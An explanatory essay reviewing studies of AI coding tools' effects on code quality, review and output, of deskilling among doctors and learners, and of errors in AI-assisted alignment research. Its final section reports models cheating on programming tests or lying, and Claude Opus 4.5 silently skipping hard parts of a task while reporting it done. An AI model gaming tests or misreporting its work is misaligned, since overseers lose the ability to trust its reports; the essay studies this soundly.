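Heavy users' code is less stable than non-users' if they write four times as much durable code, but slightly more stable if they write ten times as much. Suppose a non-user writes 100 lines that last and 20 that someone soon rewrites, for a churn rate of 17%. A heavy user with nine times as many rewritten lines has 180. With four times as much durable code, her churn rate is 180 ÷ 580, or 31%. With ten times as much, it is 180 ÷ 1,180, or 15%.

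Neither multiple measures the effect of AI, because heavy users differ from other developers. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) reports that heavy users were already contributing more than their peers a year earlier. *The AI Multiplier Effect*, by GitClear's partner on the report, GitKraken, isolates AI's own contribution and puts the improvement at about 25% a year. The same caution applies to churn, because people who write far more code have more of it to rewrite, whether or not they use AI.

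Harding's comments to LeadDev later in 2026 were milder. He said that duplication had not risen as much as before and that churn had risen "only somewhat". In another article, LeadDev reports that duplication, churn and review time grew more slowly than the amount of code, and that the heaviest AI users needed slightly less review time for the durable code they delivered.

### Comparing projects before and after they adopt a tool

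Difference-in-differences is a method for separating a tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose programmers on one project add 1,000 lines a month before they adopt an AI tool and 1,500 afterwards. Over the same months, similar projects without the tool go from 1,000 lines to 1,200. The adopters gained 500 lines a month, but they would probably have gained 200 of those without the tool, so its estimated effect is 300 lines a month.

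effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

He et al. used this method to study Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. They searched GitHub for projects that had saved a Cursor settings file and treated the file's date as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

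To find similar projects without Cursor, the researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each project was to adopt it, based on the project's age and its activity over the previous six months and earlier. They matched each adopter with the three non-adopters in the same programming language whose estimates were closest to its own. Many adopters shared a match, so the comparison group contained 1,380 projects.

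Projects adopted Cursor in different months, so one that adopted it in November could still serve as a comparison in September, but after November its figures included the effect of Cursor. The researchers' main method therefore used only months without Cursor to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without it, then averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures. They used logarithms, so an average difference of β means a change of 100 × (e^β − 1)%. For complexity, β was 0.348, an increase of 41.6%.

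The method assumes that, without Cursor, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other projects. Under the main method, the two groups did follow similar trends before adoption, but nobody can check whether that would have continued. A team might install Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, and the feature would then add lines and complexity that look like effects of the tool.

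In the first month after adoption, developers added an estimated 3.8 times as many lines as they otherwise would have (the paper's summary gives a range of three to five times). The gain fell to 48% in the second month and was not significant after that. Warnings rose by an average of 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high after the gain in output disappeared.

He et al. also analysed the data in two other ways. The older method, two-way fixed effects, compares later adopters with projects that already use Cursor, which can bias the result. The cohort method estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and averages the estimates.

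| Average change after adoption | Main method | Older method | Cohort method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |

The paper's discussion also gives the rise in complexity as 25.1%, but the results it cites for that figure show 41.6%. None of the estimates is 25.1%, and the closest is 26.0%, from the older method. Anyone quoting the study should use 41.6% and say that it comes from the main method.

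The cohort method found no harm to quality, which is a more serious problem. He and colleagues suggest that each month's group had too few projects to detect an effect, but that is probably not the whole explanation. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the 95% interval for complexity runs from 23% lower to 20% higher under the cohort method and from 27% to 57% higher under the main one, so the two ranges do not overlap. The methods also adjust differently for things that change after adoption, and He and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on when such adjustments help. The early burst of output, which all three methods found, is therefore better supported than the lasting rise in warnings and complexity.

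Even if the rise is real, much of it comes from having more code. When the researchers adjusted for each project's size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher. The extra complexity may slow later work, but by their estimate it would have to roughly triple to cancel the initial gain. They think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

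The matching was imperfect too. Before adoption, the Cursor projects averaged 1,076 pull requests and the matched projects averaged 266, though a few huge projects account for much of that gap. Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with the usual practice of the time rather than with unassisted work. It covers tools and models from 2024 and 2025.

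### Whether written instructions reduce the damage

Results for coding agents look similar on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18% after open-source projects adopted agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those projects to see whether the increases differed when a team had saved written instructions for its AI tools, such as coding standards or rules about what an agent may change.

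They concentrated on projects whose first observed AI tool was an agent. About 214 of these had no written instructions, and about 182 had them. Complexity rose by 53% and warnings by 24% in the projects without instructions, compared with 27% and 14% in those with them. The number of commits rose in both groups.

The evidence for this remedy is weak, although it looks easy to apply. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, a difference in complexity this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if instructions had no effect. Projects with instructions were also more popular and more active, and their maintainers may have been more careful in other ways. Fewer than 4% of these projects had saved any instructions before the month they adopted the agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis. A team could test it by randomly choosing which of its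 projects get written instructions before the agents start work.

### Following each problem to see how long it lasts

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced code problems to individual commits, since a project's total number of warnings does not show which changes caused them. They collected 302,600 AI-assisted commits from 6,299 GitHub projects, identified by the author's name, the email address or a note in the commit record. They ran automated checks on the code before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still present in the latest version of the project.

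About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. These commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, an average of more than 17 each. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that silently ignores errors. Another 6% could make a program fail, and 5% were possible security weaknesses.

In Intel's software for depth cameras, for example, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed when it reached that line. The bug stayed in the code for about three weeks before a maintainer fixed it.

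Of the problems that the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). If programmers were fixing problems at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the older ones should have remained. Perhaps programmers fix most problems early or not at all, though the older commits also came from earlier tools and different projects.

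The AI-assisted commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Counting only new problems would make the assistants' effect on code smells look much worse than it was.

Liu and colleagues included no comparison with unassisted commits because developers often use AI without leaving any trace in the record, which makes it hard to find code that people certainly wrote alone. The 22.7% therefore describes how long these problems last, but does not show that AI made anything worse. Earlier research found that code smells in human-written programs can also survive for a long time. Two of the researchers inspected 99 of the problems that the automated checks reported and found that about 14% were false alarms.

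### When a company counts accepted changes

Companies can follow their own developers more closely than outsiders can follow open-source projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured as accepted pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

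The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the typical request became larger, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. But some of the increase happened among all developers at once and may have had causes other than AI. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times gave lower estimates of the average effect of adoption, 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero.

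Quality held up on the usual measures. The share of pull requests that the firm accepted dropped only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. The paper takes this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but gives several reasons why these measures could miss a slower one.

One reason is that the firm's review process changed. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. If acceptance has become easier, a stable acceptance rate is weak evidence that quality held steady. The number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, 11 had no human review. Afterward there were about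 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and 32% of them, or about 99, had no human review.

The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. If a team used to make 100 changes a month, 2 of them reverts, it would now make 180, with 2.8 reverts, and its revert rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%. According to the paper, reverts and quick repairs also miss defects that surface later and code that has become harder to maintain. Developers may also have chosen safer tasks for AI, which would make the AI-assisted changes look better than they should.

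Bug fixes grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier level. This could mean that developers finally had time to fix old bugs or that AI was creating new ones. The researchers could not tell, because they had no access to the firm's bug reports. A company that links each fix to the change that caused the bug could tell which from its own records.

The firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A firm that counts only accepted changes would miss these increases and the extra time its reviewers spend.

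More code does not necessarily lead to more software in use, either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The extra code may be waiting for testing, it may have added more improvements to each release, or nobody may have needed it. The gap does not measure harm, but it is a good reason to check what the extra work achieves.

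### Letting software approve changes

Meta lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the company's code. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused failures in live services a fiftieth as often.

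RADAR only approves changes that are likely to be safe anyway, so these figures do not show that automated review is safer than human review. It excludes sensitive code, and a separate model predicts how risky each change is. By default, RADAR considers only the safest 5% of changes that people write, while the limit for changes from automated tools is usually the safest 20% or 50%. A language model then reads most of the remaining changes and rejects any that look risky.

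Suppose low-risk changes cause 1 incident per 10,000 changes and all others cause 50 per 10,000, regardless of who reviews them. If RADAR reviews only low-risk changes, those changes will have a fiftieth of the incident rate of the others even if its reviews prevent no incidents. Adams and colleagues say their comparison is not a causal estimate.

Experts at Meta examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence is more direct and reassuring, although it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

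Automation cut the median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review by 35%. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from submission to completion. A duration cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

Meta could compare the two kinds of review fairly by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and following both groups for the same period. Incidents among these changes are rare, so the test would need a large sample, but RADAR was already reviewing up to 25,000 changes a day.

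### Whether other programmers can maintain the code

Reverts and incidents are poor measures of how hard a program is to work on, and the people who run into that difficulty are often not the ones who used AI. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub Copilot became available as a preview in 2021. It used difference-in-differences to compare projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages.

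The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits once Copilot was available. The core developers, who know the projects best, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before they met the projects' standards. A contributor who looked only at their own output would see a clear gain and miss the extra work that fell to the core developers.

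The tool in that study is now five years old, and the comparison by language does not show which contributors used it. Anything else that affected some languages more than others could explain part of the result. The increase in rework is small, but the shift in who does which work is more striking. A team can look for this shift by recording the hours its senior members spend on other people's code changes.

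A maintainability trial tests directly whether AI-assisted code is harder to change. Some programmers build a feature with AI and others build the same feature without it. The experimenters then ask different programmers, chosen at random, to extend the code without knowing how each version was written. They measure how long this takes and how good the extended program is. The trial needs many pieces of code from each group, since a few unusually good or bad ones could otherwise determine the result.

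*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled experiment in which later developers built on code that others had written with AI help. According to He and colleagues' study of the firm, the experiment did not find that this code was harder to maintain.

This is hard to reconcile with the lasting rise in complexity in the Cursor study, unless that rise came mostly from the choice of method or made little practical difference to the people working on the code. Complexity scores were designed for human-written programs, and a higher score does not always mean the code takes longer to change. But an experiment can test only a limited amount of code over a limited time, so it could miss problems that build up as a team accepts thousands of lightly reviewed changes. A company could look for such problems by giving programmers the same kind of task in older and newer parts of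 its code every few months and recording whether the task takes longer where AI has written more of the code.

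## Testing what people can do once the AI is taken away

Even code that is easy to maintain needs programmers who can maintain it. AI may change people's skills as well as their work, and a change in skills will not show in their output while they are using the tool. To detect it, somebody has to ask them to do part of the work without AI.

### Three explanations for a poor result

If people who have used AI do badly without it, a single unassisted test cannot show why. They may have lost a skill they once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. They may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the part of the work that would have taught them. Or they may still have the skill but try less hard, because working alone feels slow just after getting instant answers from an assistant.

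| What happened | Test that reveals it | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Test experienced people before they get the tool and after months of use, alongside similar people who never get it | Users' scores fall, the others' do not, and a reward for right answers does not close the gap |
| Skill never learned | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the tool, then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later | Both groups improve, but the users improve less |
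| Reduced effort | Test people as soon as the tool is gone, and again a day or more later with a reward for right answers | Users skip more at first, and the gap shrinks by the later test |

Failure to learn is easy to overlook because nobody's score falls. Suppose beginners start at 40% on a test and reach 70% after six months without AI, or 60% with it. A manager who tests only the AI users will see a gain of 20 points and not realise that it could have been 30.

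### Experienced doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this rate to check whether 19 doctors at four Polish centres had lost skill. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

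In late 2021, the centres installed a system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The simple 95% interval is

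6.0 ± 1.96 × √(28.4 × 71.6 ÷ 795 + 22.4 × 77.6 ÷ 648) = 6.0 ± 4.5

or, before rounding, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This formula treats the 1,443 examinations as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them, and they may have reacted to the tool differently. If the doctors' true changes varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to about 0 to 12 points. The changes probably did vary a good deal. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By a rough calculation, those five women account for two-thirds of the missing detections. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their early lead was partly luck.

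The patients also changed. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, with the odds of finding an adenoma still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI (interval 11% to 47%). But the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences in why people came.

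No centre went without AI over the same months, so we cannot tell what would have happened without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. He adds that tired or hurried doctors may find less. These figures may overstate the extra work, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations and the centres had stopped doing screening ones.

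The results from the days with AI are a reason to suspect that the later patients differed from the earlier ones. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done unaided a few months earlier. Yet in trials, such systems usually raise detection by about 8 points, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the system could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour lost skill, and suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also become worse at working unaided. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking whether the doctors in each trial had been using AI.

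Zhou also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Inspection times might have shown whether the doctors had lost an ability or were just looking less carefully. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience can lose a skill in three months, and thinks changed habits are a possible explanation. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

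The harm to patients is also unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

### Later colonoscopy studies

Other direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial published in June 2026 by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, did not find the same loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

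| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

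Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors relax their attention only while they are used to help, the effect would show in Poland and fade in Norway. The studies also used different measures. A doctor who began to miss very small adenomas would score worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one.

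A Japanese hospital's results make the timing explanation less convincing. Doctors there worked both with and without AI during a three-year study, much as in Poland. *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 letter, reports that unassisted detection held steady and that the doctors best at finding adenomas may even have learned from the system. But over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also had about a year and a half between their first and last phases, and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last one. None of the three studies followed doctors who never used AI over the same period.

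### Beginners who learn with an assistant

Failure to learn is easier to isolate, because researchers can choose something that nobody in the experiment knows yet. In a trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

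The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, but either gap is large. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

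The group without AI learned more, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
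| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, as well as the group without AI did. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and people chose their own approach. Those who wanted to understand the library would probably have learned more with any tool.

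The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it cannot show what people would remember a month later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with a later exam, in which about a thousand pupils practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam, when nobody had AI. A version of the chatbot designed to teach lowered exam scores much less.

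AI can also build skill if people do the practising themselves. The same paper describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about five-sixths of an untrained group.

AI may give professionals abilities that they lose when it is taken away. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues recruited 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom could not program, for a trial of data-science tasks. Half received ChatGPT and some training in using it, and the others learned to use websites where programmers answer questions. Among the 487 who handed in work, those with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction, on a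 scale that compared them with professional data scientists.

Afterwards, the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it earlier did better. They had no data science skills to lose, but a manager who had seen their work might well assume they now had some. They were also worse than the other group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, so using it had not taught them when to distrust it. About half of the recruits handed in nothing, which makes all these comparisons less certain.

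### The first minutes without help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens immediately after people lose their AI assistant. They recruited 1,222 people online for three trials, with sessions of about 15 minutes. Some participants solved problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

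| Trial | Solved after AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after AI | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could solve three by copying the assistant's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of those working alone but only 3% of those with AI. The second trial instead excluded people based on a short test they took before they had the assistant, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

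Skipping explains only part of the remaining gap. In the second trial, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted (71 ÷ 90), compared with 83% for those who had worked alone (77 ÷ 93). If the AI group had skipped no more problems than the other group, the 6-point gap between them would have been about 2 points smaller. The rest could reflect less careful work. It could also reflect less practice, because the people working alone had just solved a series of similar problems by hand and seen corrections when they made mistakes.

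The losses were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used the assistant. All three groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. As in Anthropic's trial, people chose how to use the assistant, so the pattern does not prove that asking for answers caused the drop.

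Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after the AI was taken away. Another test the next day, with a small payment for each right answer, would help show whether people had learned less or had briefly stopped trying.

### Whether people notice the difference

Unassisted tests can also show whether people know how well they do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Othello, a board game won by the player with more discs at the end. In it, 111 people finished a partly played game with a chatbot's help, and 100 did so alone. Everyone then played two similar endings without help.

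While they had the chatbot, the assisted players ended with about 27 discs on average and the others with 22. In the unassisted games, they were only 0.25 discs ahead, with an interval from 0.58 behind to 1.09 ahead, so they did not reliably do better. But they rated their success in those games higher, at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.51 for people who had never had help.

People sometimes judge their learning correctly, though. In Anthropic's trial, the programmers who used AI learned less than the others and reported learning less. Perhaps people notice a gap in their knowledge more easily after struggling with unfamiliar code than after playing a board game, but nobody has tested this.

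In Li and colleagues' experiment, players who did better with the chatbot's help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). One player sent only "where?!" and then "now?" four times, followed the advice, and narrowly won. The same player then averaged 24 discs out of 64 alone, below the typical score. Players who explained their reasoning to the chatbot tended to do better afterwards, though they may have been more interested in the game. An employer who judges staff only by their assisted work could misjudge who would cope without the tool.

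### A test schedule for a workplace

A workplace can combine the designs above. It should choose tasks that people would have to do themselves if the tool failed or gave bad advice, and leave out those nobody will need to do by hand again.

| When | What people do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrives | Three short tasks without AI | Each person's starting level |
| After one month | One unassisted task straight after assisted work, and another the next morning | How much of any gap comes from reduced effort |
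| Every three months | Two unassisted tasks, and one in which they look for known errors in the tool's output | Lost skill, slower learning and ability to check the tool |
| After a year | Two unassisted tasks after a week without the tool | Whether people recover with a little practice |

The comparison group takes the same tests on the same days. The fairest way to create one is to introduce the tool in stages, choosing at random which teams get it first. The tool's effect is the difference between the two groups' changes, as in the Cursor study. If the first teams' average score falls by 4 points over a year while the waiting teams' average rises by 3 from ordinary experience, the estimated loss is 7 points.

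If everyone already has the tool, it is too late to measure what they have lost. The employer can still randomly choose some people to do one kind of task without the tool each week and see whether they begin to score higher than the rest on the quarterly tests. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such scheduled practice for doctors, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately.

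The tests should come in several versions of similar difficulty, and each person should take them in random order. Graders should not know who has been using the tool. Recording skipped questions and time spent helps to separate effort from ability. People will try harder and hide less if the employer uses the results to judge the tool rather than to rank staff.

Researchers have to make sure that people taking unassisted tests don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. About 25% did so in the next pilot, despite a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a recruitment service that allowed screen recording.

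The number of people needed depends on d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people. The gap in Anthropic's trial, with a d of 0.74, would take 29 people per group. A d of 0.3, which could still matter in a demanding job, takes 174. The baseline test reduces these numbers. If people's first scores have a correlation of r with their later ones, adjusting for the first scores multiplies the requirement by 1 − r². With an r of 0.7, 174 people become 89. Assigning whole teams raises the number again.

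### When a lost skill matters

Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly, because calculators are cheap, reliable and always available. If an AI tool is just as dependable, the results people get with it matter more than what they could do without it.

This argument has some force in colonoscopy. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals, where an AI system raised detection among doctors of every skill level. If AI adds 8 points to detection when it is on, as in the trials, and doctors who get used to it find 6 points less when it is off, the system would have to be off for more than 57% of examinations (8 ÷ 14) before patients lost out on average. But this assumes that the 8 points last. In the Polish study, detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI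 was introduced. If lost skill was the reason, patients would gain nothing even from a system that never failed.

The availability of AI is also harder to guarantee for some kinds of work than others. A hospital can keep a detection system running almost all the time, but a programmer may have to repair a service during the same network failure that cut off the assistant. A rarely used skill can then matter a great deal, which is why pilots practise for engine failures that most of them will never have.

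Even when a tool is available, it can be wrong, and its user may need the skill it replaced to notice the error. The weak scores on finding errors in Anthropic's trial are therefore more worrying than the overall gap. Programmers who let an assistant write their code still have to judge whether it works, and the trial suggests they learn less about how to do that. The same concern applies to researchers who judge AI-written research.

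But checking work does not always take the same skill as doing it. Someone who could not have written a program can still run it on cases with known answers, and an editor can spot a contradiction in a report on an unfamiliar subject. The quiz only approximates reviewing an assistant's work on the job. The quarterly search for known errors tests this ability directly, because it gives a miss rate for people who have used the tool and for the comparison group. If long-term users do worse on unassisted tasks but catch as many of the tool's errors as the comparison group, the employer can probably accept the loss of skill, provided the tool rarely fails.

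## Why errors in AI-assisted alignment research are harder to notice

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and AI now does much of this work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that by January Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and doing most of the reading of transcripts (records of what a model did in a test). Claude also helped measure how well aligned new models were. In these tests, one AI puts the model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another AI grades the result. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available.

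In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Like the staff surveys of programmers, the poll measures how much people value the tools, not how the tools affect the work.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that errors in AI-assisted alignment research could go unnoticed until it is too late to correct them. Deliberate sabotage by an AI would be a further danger, but their argument assumes there is none.

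### The argument step by step

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a plan in which today's AI agents help to align a more capable generation, which then helps to align the one after it. At each stage, somebody has to decide whether the new system is safe enough to use. The researchers call the basis for that decision an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an estimate of how likely the system is to be safe. It may be a formal report or one person's judgement. A mistaken assessment can affect later ones, because the approved system will help to assess its successor.

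The first premise is that researchers cannot measure alignment directly. A developer cannot give a powerful system a real opportunity to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers have to use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. If a model answers honestly in 98% of test conversations, somebody still has to judge whether it would be honest during a month-long job in which lying would help it and nobody was checking.

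Judging what a test implies about situations that nobody has tried is a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one without clear success criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they could not write down a rule for recognising one. But when experts judge what a test implies, they may disagree, or agree and all be wrong. An AI trained on their judgements would learn the same mistakes.

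Even routine work involves such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and which borderline cases to report. A researcher who reads only the final figure does not see those decisions.

The remaining premise is that AI developers may not get the chance to correct a mistake. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and their long error did little harm. But an AI developer with an overconfident safety assessment may deploy the system before anybody finds the error, and if the system can do irreversible harm, the developer gets no second attempt.

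This premise is much less convincing for models whose failures developers can survive and correct. Leike says that some models from early 2025 cheated on programming tests or lied, and that fairly simple changes to training made later models much better aligned. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with future systems that are too dangerous to improve by trial and error. Leike's evidence of improvement also comes partly from automated tests, which are themselves proxies for alignment.

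### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also rely on proxies and misjudge them, so Bowkis and colleagues need to show that AI makes the problem worse. They give five reasons, some supported by much more evidence than others.

Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The errors that remain in AI-written research will then tend to be those that reviewers do not recognise. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but they have not been trained on millions of graded attempts.

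In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published experiment. The model often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report. The skipped parts were typically harder ones that a program could not easily check. Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially where checking is hard.

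This is one person's experience with models that have since been replaced, on tasks he describes as unusually long and difficult. In April he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

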